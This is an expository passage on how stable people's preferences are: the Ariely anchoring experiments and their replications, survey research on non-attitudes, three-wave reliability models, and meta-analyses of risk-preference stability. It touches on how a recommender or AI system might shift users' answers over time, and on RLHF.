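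They explain this by proposing that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Suppose she would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. When asked whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, she could answer either way. If she happens to say yes, she has to price it at $25 or more, and the rare bottle higher still. Her later answers follow from the first, and they would look just as sensible if she had said no and priced everything lower.

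Ariely and colleagues next tested something people could sample in full, an unpleasant high-pitched noise played over headphones, because the students might have known too little about the products to price them well. In this second experiment, 132 people, most of them MIT students, heard the noise for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, some considered 50 cents, and the rest were not given a price. Over nine trials, they all named the lowest payment they would take to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, under a procedure that rewards honest prices. The group with the 50-cent anchor asked for an average of 59.6 cents, the 10-cent group for 39.8 and the group without an anchor for 43.9. All three groups asked for more when the noise was longer, in similar proportions, and the overall averages for the three durations were 28, 49 and 66 cents.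 The gap between the high- and low-anchor groups did not close over the nine trials, even though people heard the noise again whenever the computer's offer was higher than their price.

Bidding in a market did not remove the effect of the anchor either. In the fourth experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen to noises. Those who had considered $1.00 bid an average of $2.11 for the longest noise, and those who had considered 10 cents bid 67 cents. Bids became more alike within each group, but not between the two anchors. This is a problem for the discovered preference hypothesis, because the price the bidders converged on depended on an arbitrary starting figure.

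The pattern also appears without money. In the sixth experiment, 59 people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. On average, those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate 162 seconds. Both groups would tolerate more noise to avoid a larger drink.

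### How far the first answer carries over

In the third experiment the noises lasted up to ten minutes, and each of the 90 students was given an anchor from their own social security number. Half of them priced 100 seconds of noise first, then 300, then 600, and the others went in the reverse order. The first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. For the 300-second noise, the students who had started with the short noise went up to $5.56, and those who had started with the long one went down to $3.65. By the last trial the first group wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds and the second wanted $2.01 for 100. The students asked for more money for longer noises, as a person with settled preferences would, but the price of a given noise depended on which noise had come first.

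The fifth experiment tested whether people treat anchors as information. In it, 44 students priced three different but similarly unpleasant noises, each after a new anchor. The anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 cents for the others.

| Noise | Price with rising anchors | Price with falling anchors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.5 cents | 72.8 cents | 39.3 |
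| Second | 43.5 cents | 63.2 cents | 19.7 |
| Third | 45.3 cents | 63.1 cents | 17.8 |

By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three figures, but those who had started with 90 cents still asked for more than those who had started with 10. They had not yet heard this noise when they saw the 90-cent anchor. About half of the initial gap disappeared after one question, and most of the rest remained. People who took the figures as evidence of what a noise was worth should have asked for about the same price in either order, and people who followed only the latest anchor should have asked for more when the last figure they saw was 90 cents rather than 10.

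People also became more sensitive to the amount offered. At the first question, 55 per cent would have listened again for 10 cents and 73 per cent for 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this small. At the third, 41 per cent would have listened again for 10 cents and 82 per cent for 90 cents. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people acquire a stable minimum price as they answer.

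The anchors had less influence on judgments outside the pricing task. After the third experiment, the students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and the ranking showed no detectable relation to the anchor. After the fifth experiment, 72 per cent of the rising-anchor group and 64 per cent of the falling-anchor group preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These samples were too small to exclude modest effects. Still, the simplest interpretation is that the students knew how unpleasant the noise was but not how to express that in cents. *Coherent Arbitrariness* is thus better evidence for constructed prices than for constructed likes and dislikes. However, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, casts doubt on whether people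 can tell if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

### Weaker anchors in later experiments

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation with common goods and found very weak anchoring, both when people stated the most they would pay and when they stated the least they would accept. The correlations between anchor and price were generally much lower than in the table above, and the prices in the highest and lowest fifths were closer together. They found no anchoring for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List also reported weaker effects in 2014. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, pooled earlier data on willingness to pay with new replications and also found weaker effects than in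 the original study.

Anchoring in general is much better established. Klein and colleagues gave people a figure that was far too high or too low before asking for estimates such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago, and found effects of between 1.17 and 2.42 standard deviations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average difference between high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations, which stays large after corrections for publication bias. But this average covers judgments of every kind, and the results vary widely. The effects are smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, when it comes from a different dimension than the answer, or when people have an incentive to answer well. In the shopping experiment, the anchor was in effect a random number, and the students had an incentive to answer well because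 they might have to buy. The threefold difference in prices is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of a random number. The carry-over across three noises also comes from a single experiment, with 44 students.

The logical point still holds after the replications, because the answers in the original experiments were orderly and also depended on the anchor. But the replications mean that one should attribute less of people's consistency to arbitrary first answers, at least for ordinary goods and lotteries.

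### Consistency without an earlier preference

Suppose that people have no price in mind for a film rental until a service first asks them. Each person then settles on a figure a, which depends on whatever number was on the screen. From then on she answers a plus noise. Let a have variance A across people and let the noise have variance s. The test-retest correlation, which is the correlation across people between answers to the same question on two occasions, is then

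A / (A + s).

With A = 9 and s = 1, the correlation is 0.9. People who had had a price in mind for years, with the same spread and the same noise, would also produce a correlation of 0.9. The lag test can't distinguish the two cases either, because it gives a flat line in both. High consistency over time shows that something has persisted since the first question, but not that a preference existed before it.

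To find that out, the service has to vary the first question. It could show a random half of new users a price of $2 and the rest $8, then ask everyone what they would pay. If the two groups' answers stay apart, the first screen helped create the value. If they start apart and then converge, the early answers contain a temporary context effect. Ariely and colleagues could separate the anchor's effect from differences between people because they assigned the anchor at random or took it from an irrelevant number. A log in which everyone saw the same first screen doesn't allow that comparison.

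Correcting each user's answers for her susceptibility to anchoring is unlikely to work, because measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found this using more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. An experimenter can still estimate an anchor's average effect on a group without knowing which members it influenced.

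The noise experiments lasted about 25 minutes, so they don't show whether an anchored price survives for months. If it does, the first question has caused drift, but if it fades, the fading will itself produce a trend in the log. A user who began at $8 because of the anchor might slide to $5 over a year with no further influence from the service. In a model fitted to her answers, the slide would appear as an effect of whatever the service had recommended in the meantime.

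The effect of a penalty on shifting preferences depends heavily on its baseline. If a service measures shifts from each user's first recorded answer, it incurs no penalty for suggesting a price before that answer, however much the suggestion moves the user. If a later redesign removed the suggestion and the user returned to the price she would otherwise have named, that shift would count as manipulation.

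## Political opinions asked again years later

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same questions about eight issues, including school desegregation, foreign aid and job guarantees. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed their answers in 1964. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Converse thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent, though he based this on their votes rather than on repeated interviews. Voters' loyalty to a party was far more stable than their opinions on any of the issues.

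Converse noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their 1958 answers did. If many of the people who switched sides had drifted to a new opinion between interviews, the correlation should have been weaker over four years than over two, just as drift makes the line rise in the lag test.

Converse concluded that most of the public either held fixed opinions or had no opinion and answered as if by tossing a coin. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. People may give one to avoid disappointing the interviewer or seeming ignorant.

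Converse tested the two-group model on the least stable question, which asked whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. If the model is right, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. For people who had not changed sides, he expected a correlation of 0.47. He found correlations of 0.004 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. By his estimate, less than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The other issues fitted the model less well, which he attributed to a small third group of people who had changed their minds.

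In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that people have stable opinions but can give different answers because survey questions and their response categories are vague. He estimated that the resulting error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. He also pointed out that Converse's questions had to be reworded for members of Congress because the originals were too simplistic for them to answer easily.

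If inconsistent answers come from people without opinions, as Converse argued, they should be much more common among those who know little about politics. Achen found only slight differences. However, Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite two later analyses that measured political knowledge with factual tests and found less random variation among the better informed. This supports Converse's explanation somewhat, although informed people may also find vague questions easier to interpret. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* describes the debate between the two explanations as long-standing and still central to several fields.

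### Separating noise from change with three interviews

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method for separating noise from change when the same people answer the same question three times. It estimates reliability, R, which is the share of the variance in answers that is not noise. It also estimates stability, S, which is the correlation between people's latent preferences on two occasions, after removing noise.

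Suppose that answers have a variance of 1 on each occasion. The latent preferences then contribute R of it and the noise contributes the rest. Noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on another, so only the latent preferences can make two sets of answers correlate. The correlation between the first and second interviews is therefore

r12 = R × S12,

and for the second and third interviews it is

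r23 = R × S23.

Heise also assumed that once we know someone's latent preference at the second interview, her preference at the first tells us nothing more about the third. The stability over the whole period is then the product of the two shorter ones, so

r13 = R × S12 × S23.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves the reliability, and dividing the third by the second leaves the stability between the first two interviews:

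R = r12 × r23 / r13 and S12 = r13 / r23.

Now take a question for which r12 and r23 are both 0.5. The conclusion depends on r13.

| r13 | Reliability | Stability between interviews | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | All noise, no change |
| 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.80 | Some of each |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | All change, no noise |

With only two interviews, the researcher could not tell the three cases apart, because R × S12 = 0.5 in all of them. Converse's data were close to the first case, since the correlations hardly fell over the longer interval. This is good evidence that most of the inconsistency was not lasting change. It does not settle his dispute with Achen, because both expected flat correlations.

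### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that errors are independent, that reliability is the same at every interview, and that a person's underlying opinion at each interview depends only on their opinion at the one before. If any of these assumptions fails, the effect can be mistaken for something else.

If people repeat answers they remember, their errors are not independent. The lag test has the same problem. Suppose that preferences never change and that reliability is 0.5, so all three correlations should be 0.5. If memory raises r12 and r23 to 0.6, but people have forgotten their first answers by the third interview, so that r13 stays at 0.5, the formulas give a reliability of 0.72 instead of 0.5 and a stability of 0.83 instead of 1.

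Reliability can rise if people get better at answering. In that case r12 × r23 / r13 still gives the correct reliability for the second interview, but the stability estimate is wrong. If reliability rises from 0.5 at the first interview to 0.7 at the second, a preference that never changes appears to have a stability of 0.85. This pattern might appear if Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is right.

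Even when the assumptions are correct, the estimates can be poor in small samples. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, illustrates the method with test scores from 74 people. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.1. If r12 and r23 are again 0.5, an r13 of 0.3 implies a reliability of 0.83 and a stability of 0.6, while an r13 of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.5 and no change. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns of this large sampling error, especially when stability is low, and shows that minor violations of the one-step assumption can cause large bias.

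Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, found a case where they could check the result against a second source. They used the Science Citation Index to count the articles that 240 chemists published each year from 1965 to 1968. A four-year version of the model fitted the counts very well. The estimated reliability of the counts was about 0.64, and the estimated year-to-year stability of the chemists' true output was 0.95. But these estimates would mean that mistakes in the index made up more than a third of the variance in the counts, while the chemists' relative output barely changed.

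Hargens and colleagues then counted the 1967 articles again in another index, Chemical Abstracts. The two counts largely agreed, which suggested that both were accurate. In the model they preferred, each count had a reliability of about 0.94, but the number of articles a chemist actually published in one year had a correlation of only 0.64 with the number in the next. The chemists' underlying propensity to publish barely changed, but their output varied from year to year, and the original model had treated that variation as counting error.

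A model in which the two indexes had very similar errors fitted the data equally well. Hargens and colleagues rejected it because they could think of no reason for the errors to be so similar.

The same thing could happen with opinions. Someone might truly favour foreign aid in 1956, oppose it in 1958 after reading about a scandal, and favour it again in 1960. If such episodes are brief and unrelated from one interview to the next, the method counts them as noise. A researcher has no second index of what a person thought in 1958, but she could ask about foreign aid in two different ways during the same interview. If the two answers changed together between interviews, vague wording in either question would be unlikely to explain the change.

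### People without opinions or people who misreport them

Suppose a yes/no question splits the public evenly and the answers from any two interviews have a correlation of 0.5. Then 75 per cent of people give the same answer twice. In Converse's version, half of the people have fixed opinions and always repeat their answer, while the other half flip coins and repeat it half the time, which makes 75 per cent overall. In a version closer to Achen's, everyone has a fixed opinion but reports it correctly only with probability p. The share who give the same answer twice is then p² + (1 − p)², which is 75 per cent if p is 85.4 per cent.

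A third interview doesn't help. The shares who give the same answer all three times are

half fixed: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent,
all fixed: 0.854³ + 0.146³ = 62.5 per cent.

The two versions predict the same frequency for every possible sequence of three answers, so they give the same result in Converse's test. In both, the correlation between the second and third answers is zero among people who switched sides between the first two interviews and 0.67 among the rest. If people had really been changing their minds, with each new position as durable as the last, the correlation would have been 0.5 in both groups. Converse's test was therefore good evidence against lasting change, but on an evenly split yes/no question it could not have distinguished people without opinions from people who have opinions but sometimes misreport them.

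Four interviews do separate the two versions:

half fixed: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 56.3 per cent,
all fixed: 0.854⁴ + 0.146⁴ = 53.1 per cent.

The gap is only about three percentage points, so a researcher would need roughly a thousand people who took part in all four interviews for it to reach two standard errors. Real populations could also contain both kinds of people, or people who differ in accuracy, which would make the percentages harder to interpret.

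The distinction affects what one should do with inconsistent answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of non-attitudes to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings or comparisons of their outputs. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and list low test-retest reliability as one sign of them. If a developer dropped everyone who answered the same question inconsistently over three occasions, 37.5 per cent of people would be removed in either version. Those removed would all be coin-flippers in Converse's version, but would all have an opinion in Achen's. Keeping them and taking the majority of each person's three answers would recover the right opinion 94 per cent of the time in Achen's version, but coin-flippers have no opinion to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues also consider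 the content of the question, so they count wildly varying ratings of a routine greeting as non-attitudes. This is sensible because inconsistency alone does not show whether a person has an opinion.

### Opinions assembled from considerations

Converse and Achen both assumed that someone who has an opinion has a single, fixed one. Zaller and Feldman think this is rarely true. In their model, people have many considerations (reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other), and most people have some on both sides. When someone answers a question, she averages whichever considerations come to mind. Chance plays a part, and she is more likely to think of those she has thought about recently. If she isn't very interested in the issue, she may think of only one.

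The model was tested with data from a 1987 survey of 457 people in May, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions were about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Half of the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the main ideas in the question before answering it. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because the government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher's answers were not random, and the teacher apparently understood the question both times.

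Between 36 and 48 per cent of those who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 per cent of those who talked first. People with mixed considerations were also less consistent. In the group that explained its answers afterwards, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both months 87 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 59 per cent for those whose remarks were evenly divided, though there were only 7 to 11 evenly divided people per question.

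These people might have been justifying answers they had already given, in which case someone who changed her answer would also have changed her reasons. This objection applies less to the group that talked first, where the difference was in the same direction but smaller, at 73 to 88 per cent against 54 to 63. Zaller and Feldman suspect it was smaller because the people coding the remarks made more mistakes with this group.

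One of Zaller and Feldman's predictions failed. If people's answers vary because they think of too few considerations, making them think longer should make the answers more reliable. But people who talked about the issue before answering were no more consistent than those who explained their answers afterwards, and among the least politically informed they were less consistent. On aid to black Americans, the test-retest correlation among the least informed was 0.53 for those who talked first and 0.79 for those who explained afterwards. The comparison was flawed because only the people who explained afterwards were offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, an average of 38 per cent of those offered this option gave no opinion, compared with 4 per cent of those who talked first, so the people who did answer may already have had firmer opinions.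 Zaller and Feldman also raise the possibility that talking about an issue may bring up reasons at the expense of feelings, so that people answer from an unrepresentative sample of their considerations.

### What the three-wave method finds in such people

An example from Zaller and Feldman shows what result Heise's method would give here. Suppose 80 per cent of one woman's considerations on an issue are liberal and 20 per cent conservative, while her neighbour's are the reverse. Each bases every answer on one consideration drawn at random. In the long run, the woman will give a liberal answer 80 per cent of the time and her neighbour 20 per cent.

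Score a liberal answer as 1 and a conservative one as −1. Her answers then average 0.6 and her neighbour's average −0.6. If the population consists of equal numbers of people like her and people like her neighbour, the variance of these averages is 0.36 and the total variance of the answers is 1. The correlation between any two interviews is therefore 0.36, however far apart they are, and the method gives

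R = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.36 and S12 = 0.36 / 0.36 = 1.

It reports a perfectly stable latent preference hidden by a lot of noise. But nobody in this example has formed an overall opinion on the issue. The woman's latent preference of 0.6 is only the average of her considerations, and she never reports it, because each of her answers is either 1 or −1. Only the mix of considerations from which she constructs each answer is stable.

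The noise depends not only on the question but also on how many considerations the respondent draws on. If she averaged three independently drawn considerations and could answer anywhere on the scale, reliability would rise from 0.36 to 0.63. A slower interview could have this effect without any change in the wording or her beliefs.

People's answers depend on which considerations come to mind. If a campaign made every conservative consideration twice as likely to come to mind, the woman's chance of giving a liberal answer would fall from 80 per cent to 80 / (80 + 40) = 67 per cent, and her neighbour's would fall from 20 per cent to 20 / (20 + 160) = 11 per cent. Support in the population would drop from 50 to 39 per cent, although everyone would have the same considerations as before. If the campaign ran through several interviews, a fitted model would show a shift in latent preferences,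 then a shift back once the campaign ended and its effect faded. A recommender that repeatedly showed people one side of an issue could have the same effect. On the definition used here, this is a context effect, though it could last for as long as people used the service.

Real campaigns may do more than remind people of what they already think. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, note the argument that many supposed reminders work by giving people information. A new fact could become another consideration that outlasts the campaign.

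### Answers that return to where they started

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) later applied the three-interview design to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Three groups of people were interviewed three times each between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change carries over into later answers. In the settled dispositions model, a person has a fixed baseline, and events or moods move her away from it only temporarily.

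To see which model fits better, they predicted each person's third answer from a weighted average of the first two. Under active updating, the second answer should get all the weight, because it already incorporates the first. Under settled dispositions, the two answers should get equal weight, because they indicate the baseline equally well. When r12 and r23 are both 0.5, the second answer gets half the weight if r13 is 0.5, two-thirds if r13 is 0.4, and all of it if r13 is 0.25.

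About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of active updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on prominent issues such as gay rights, and in social behaviour such as going to church. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most of the observed change was either temporary or measurement error.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same questions with a method that uses all three answers rather than only predicting the last. They treated each question in each group of people as a separate data set, 536 in total. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent and active updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured active updating in all three groups: whether people read a newspaper, went to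 bars and had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

"Settled" here means that people's departures from their baseline tended not to last. Their answers could still vary, and they need not have had real opinions. As Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, the settled dispositions model also fits people who have no opinion and answer at random. It is also consistent with Zaller and Feldman's model, in which the baseline is the average of a person's considerations. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* uses 544 questions from ten panels to examine how many of the settled answers are durable opinions and how many are temporary constructs.

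The finding also concerns periods of about four years, over which slow drift is hard to see. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.5 and latent preferences have a stability of 0.9 over two years. The correlation would be 0.45 between neighbouring interviews and 0.405 between the first and the third. Kiley and Vaisey's method would give the second answer 57 per cent of the weight, close to the 50 per cent expected if nothing lasting had changed. Yet at the same rate, stability would fall to 0.59 after ten years. Vaisey and Kiley accept that some lasting change may be too rare to detect in their data, and neither of their methods can estimate how many people have changed.

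*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that lasting change after early life appears rare because the panels used to study it are short. It contrasts this with evidence from longer panels that people change after major life transitions. It uses six long-running panels to test a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible. Drift that is almost invisible over four years could still matter to someone trying to limit an AI system's influence, because people may use the system for much longer.

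## Risk preference measured repeatedly in 33 panels

Longer records exist for people's willingness to take risks. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 33 panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They split the panels by country, which gave them 57 samples. For each measure, they correlated the answers from every pair of interviews up to 20 years apart, separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group. This produced 74,264 test-retest correlations across all measures.

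There are three types of measure. Propensity questions ask people how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in an area such as health or investment. Frequency questions ask how often they do something risky, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week. In behavioural tasks, people choose between lotteries or play games for real or imaginary money. In one game, people earn more each time they pump a simulated balloon, but they earn nothing from that balloon if it bursts.

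| | Propensity | Frequency | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retest correlations | 24,054 | 48,536 | 1,674 |
| Reliability (95% interval) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) |
| Most reliable area | Recreation, 0.66 | Smoking, 0.91 | Investment, 0.33 |
| Least reliable area | Work, 0.52 | Ethics, 0.18 | Insurance, 0.21 |
| Variance explained by interval | 5.2% | 6.9% | 2.6% |
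| Variance explained by age | 2.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

The last two rows refer to variance among the retest correlations, not among people. The tasks' low reliability is surprising because most tasks average over many trials, which should reduce noise, while most propensity and frequency measures consist of a single question.

Across all three types, the features that Bagaïni and colleagues recorded explain about half of the variance in retest correlations. The area of life accounts for 13.5 per cent, the interval between tests for 6.8, age for 5.4 and the type of measure for 4.2. The largest share, 18.8 per cent, comes from differences between the panels, such as the quality of data collection. A retest correlation from one survey may therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in another.

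### A curve for noise and change

To separate noise from change, Bagaïni and colleagues used a model from Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*. It gives the expected correlation between answers t years apart as

r(t) = R × (c × (a^t − 1) + 1).

Here R is the reliability, c is the share of the reliable variance that changes, and a is the correlation of the changing part with itself one year later. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives a version that is easier to interpret:

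r(t) = R × ((1 − c) + c × a^t).

At an interval of zero, a^t is 1 and the correlation equals R, so any gap between the correlation and 1 is noise. As the interval grows, a^t shrinks towards zero and the correlation falls towards R × (1 − c), the part of the variance that never changes. The value of a determines how long changes last. Half of a typical change remains after about three years if a is 0.8, and after one year if a is 0.5.

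The table compares two invented sets of values.

| Years apart | Noisy but steady (R = 0.5, c = 0.2, a = 0.8) | Accurate but changing (R = 0.8, c = 0.7, a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On a graph, the first curve would start halfway up and stay nearly flat. The second would start high, fall steeply for about five years and then level off. They would cross at about 0.45 after a little under three years, and a single retest at that point could not distinguish them.

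The three-wave method assumes that c is 1, and so that the correlation eventually falls to zero. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) points out that three interviews are not enough to test this assumption, and that correlations level off above zero if part of a trait never changes. If the true values are R = 0.6, c = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the correlation is 0.45 over one year and 0.375 over two. The three-wave formulas then give a reliability of 0.54 and a yearly stability of 0.83, which seem reasonable. But they predict a correlation of 0.09 after ten years, when the true value is 0.30. A drift model built on them would greatly exaggerate how much people change in the long run.

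Bagaïni and colleagues found some change and some long-term stability in all three types of measure, with broadly similar patterns. The measures differed mainly in reliability, which helps explain why the correlations for tasks fell less over time. If c were 0.5 and a were 0.8 for every measure, the correlation would fall over ten years from 0.61 to 0.34 for propensity questions and from 0.25 to 0.14 for tasks. The smaller drop would not mean that tasks measure a steadier preference. For personality traits, Replication Index's *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019) reports an estimate that about 70 per cent of the reliable variance is stable, which corresponds to a c of 0.3.

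Stability also depends on age. Propensity answers and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use are most stable in middle age. Reports about driving and ethical behaviour are less stable overall and change more in young adulthood and midlife. Bagaïni and colleagues found no clear age pattern for tasks and no substantial difference in stability between men and women on any type of measure. A model of self-rated risk preference that used one rate of drift for everybody would probably predict too little change for teenagers and too much for people in their forties.

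### Changes that the curve misses

R is extrapolated to an interval of zero, because surveys don't repeat a question with no time in between. Most of the correlations come from the shorter part of the 20-year range, but the shortest interval for which Bagaïni and colleagues plot predictions by age is six months. Anything that affects answers but fades in much less than six months looks like noise.

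Suppose that half of the variance in a task's results is error, a quarter reflects a lasting preference, and a quarter reflects a mood whose correlation with itself halves every two weeks. Results from two sessions would have a correlation of 0.50 on the same day, 0.27 eight weeks apart, and 0.25 six months apart. A curve fitted only to intervals of six months or more would give a reliability of 0.25, the same as the estimate for tasks, as if three-quarters of the variance were error.

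The long-term estimates for tasks are also weak. Few panels repeat tasks, probably because tasks need lengthy instructions and sometimes payments, and the panels that do repeat them tend to use shorter intervals. Only about 2 per cent of the correlations come from tasks, so there is little evidence about where the curve for tasks levels off.

The curve also can't show a change that affects everyone equally. If a campaign made every respondent 10 points more cautious, their positions relative to one another would stay the same, and so would the correlations. Anyone trying to detect a system's influence on its users would therefore also need to track the users' average answers.

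### Low agreement between measures

Bagaïni and colleagues also correlated different measures that the same people completed in the same wave of a survey. The average correlation was only 0.17. It was 0.41 between propensity questions, 0.21 between frequency questions, 0.20 between tasks, and about 0.1 or lower between measures of different types.

Noise explains part of this. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the usual correction, which divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Applied to these averages, it gives

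two propensity questions: 0.41 / 0.61 = 0.67,
two tasks: 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80,
a propensity question and a task: 0.1 / √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.26.

These figures are rough because they combine averages from different sets of measures. The figure for two tasks is probably too high, because people doing both in one session are in the same mood for each, and mood counts as noise in the retest reliability. Even with the correction, propensity questions and tasks agree poorly. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in agreement between measures.

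Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested agreement between measures more directly by giving 39 of them to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin during a single day. The average correlation was 0.20 between propensity measures, 0.08 between tasks, and 0.06 between the two types.

In a companion analysis, the team examined six of the tasks, which people had completed in one morning. They classified someone as risk-seeking if she took more risk than a person who only maximises expected winnings, and as risk-averse if she took less. Everyone was risk-averse in the balloon game, while 79 per cent were risk-seeking in a card game. Across the six tasks, 88 per cent of people switched category at least once. When the researchers shuffled the results between people, consistency was nearly the same, so most of the agreement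 came from how common each category was in each task. People's rankings were slightly more consistent, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.34.

The researchers then fitted prospect theory to the choices in three of the tasks to check whether people had stable underlying values that the tasks brought out in different ways. Median loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, was 1.36 and 1.64 in two lottery tasks but only 0.43 in the card game. People's rankings on the theory's parameters also barely agreed between tasks, with correlations of at most 0.12. Drift can't explain such differences within one morning, and correcting for measurement error left the overall pattern largely unchanged. The researchers concluded that people may construct risk preferences as they are measured, using strategies that depend on the task.

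This is a harder problem for modellers than reversals between pricing and choosing, which might occur because people apply a different rule to one stable value in each response format. In this case, the researchers modelled how people responded to the options in each task and still recovered different values.

### Poor instruments or no general preference

Frey and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion from the same participants. They looked for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for what many measures have in common. Their model explained 31 per cent of the variance in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about a fifth of the total. The general factor contributed to many of the propensity and frequency measures but explained little or none of the variance in the tasks.

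A group of 109 participants repeated the measures six months later. The general factor had a retest correlation of 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. On this reading, people do have a stable risk preference, and tasks are poor instruments for measuring it. (The tasks were more stable here than in the panels, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.63.)

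Palminteri and Chevallier (2018), in *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, give a reason why tasks might be poor measures of individual differences. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, because the average results are easier to reproduce, but these tasks are bad at distinguishing between people. If people's true scores have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75. If the variance of the true scores is 1/3 and the noise is unchanged, reliability is 0.25, even though each person answers just as consistently.

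Palminteri and Chevallier also suggest that tasks may accurately measure an attitude to risk that itself varies with mood, time of day and age. The Basel and Berlin results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. If a passing attitude to risk affected all the tasks, scores on different tasks taken the same day should correlate more strongly than scores on the same task taken six months apart. Instead, the average correlation was 0.08 between different tasks and 0.46 between repeats of the same task.

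Much of what persists therefore seems to be specific to each task. Someone may always use one strategy in the balloon game and another in the card game. This fits the idea that people construct preferences, but also the idea that the games measure skills or habits other than willingness to take risks. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, provide some support for the second idea. They found small but consistent positive correlations between cognitive ability and self-reported risk tolerance, whereas in tasks the correlation averaged zero and varied widely with the design. In the companion analysis, however, differences in numeracy did not explain the inconsistency between tasks.

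The agreement between self-reports could also be partly misleading. Palminteri and Chevallier note that people may answer similar questions similarly to present a coherent image of themselves. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, surveyed 760 people and found that general risk preference did not help predict how often they took risks once the analysis included impulsivity, sensation seeking and other characteristics. Attitudes to health and social risks still helped. Frey and colleagues' measures included scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking, so their general factor may partly reflect those traits.

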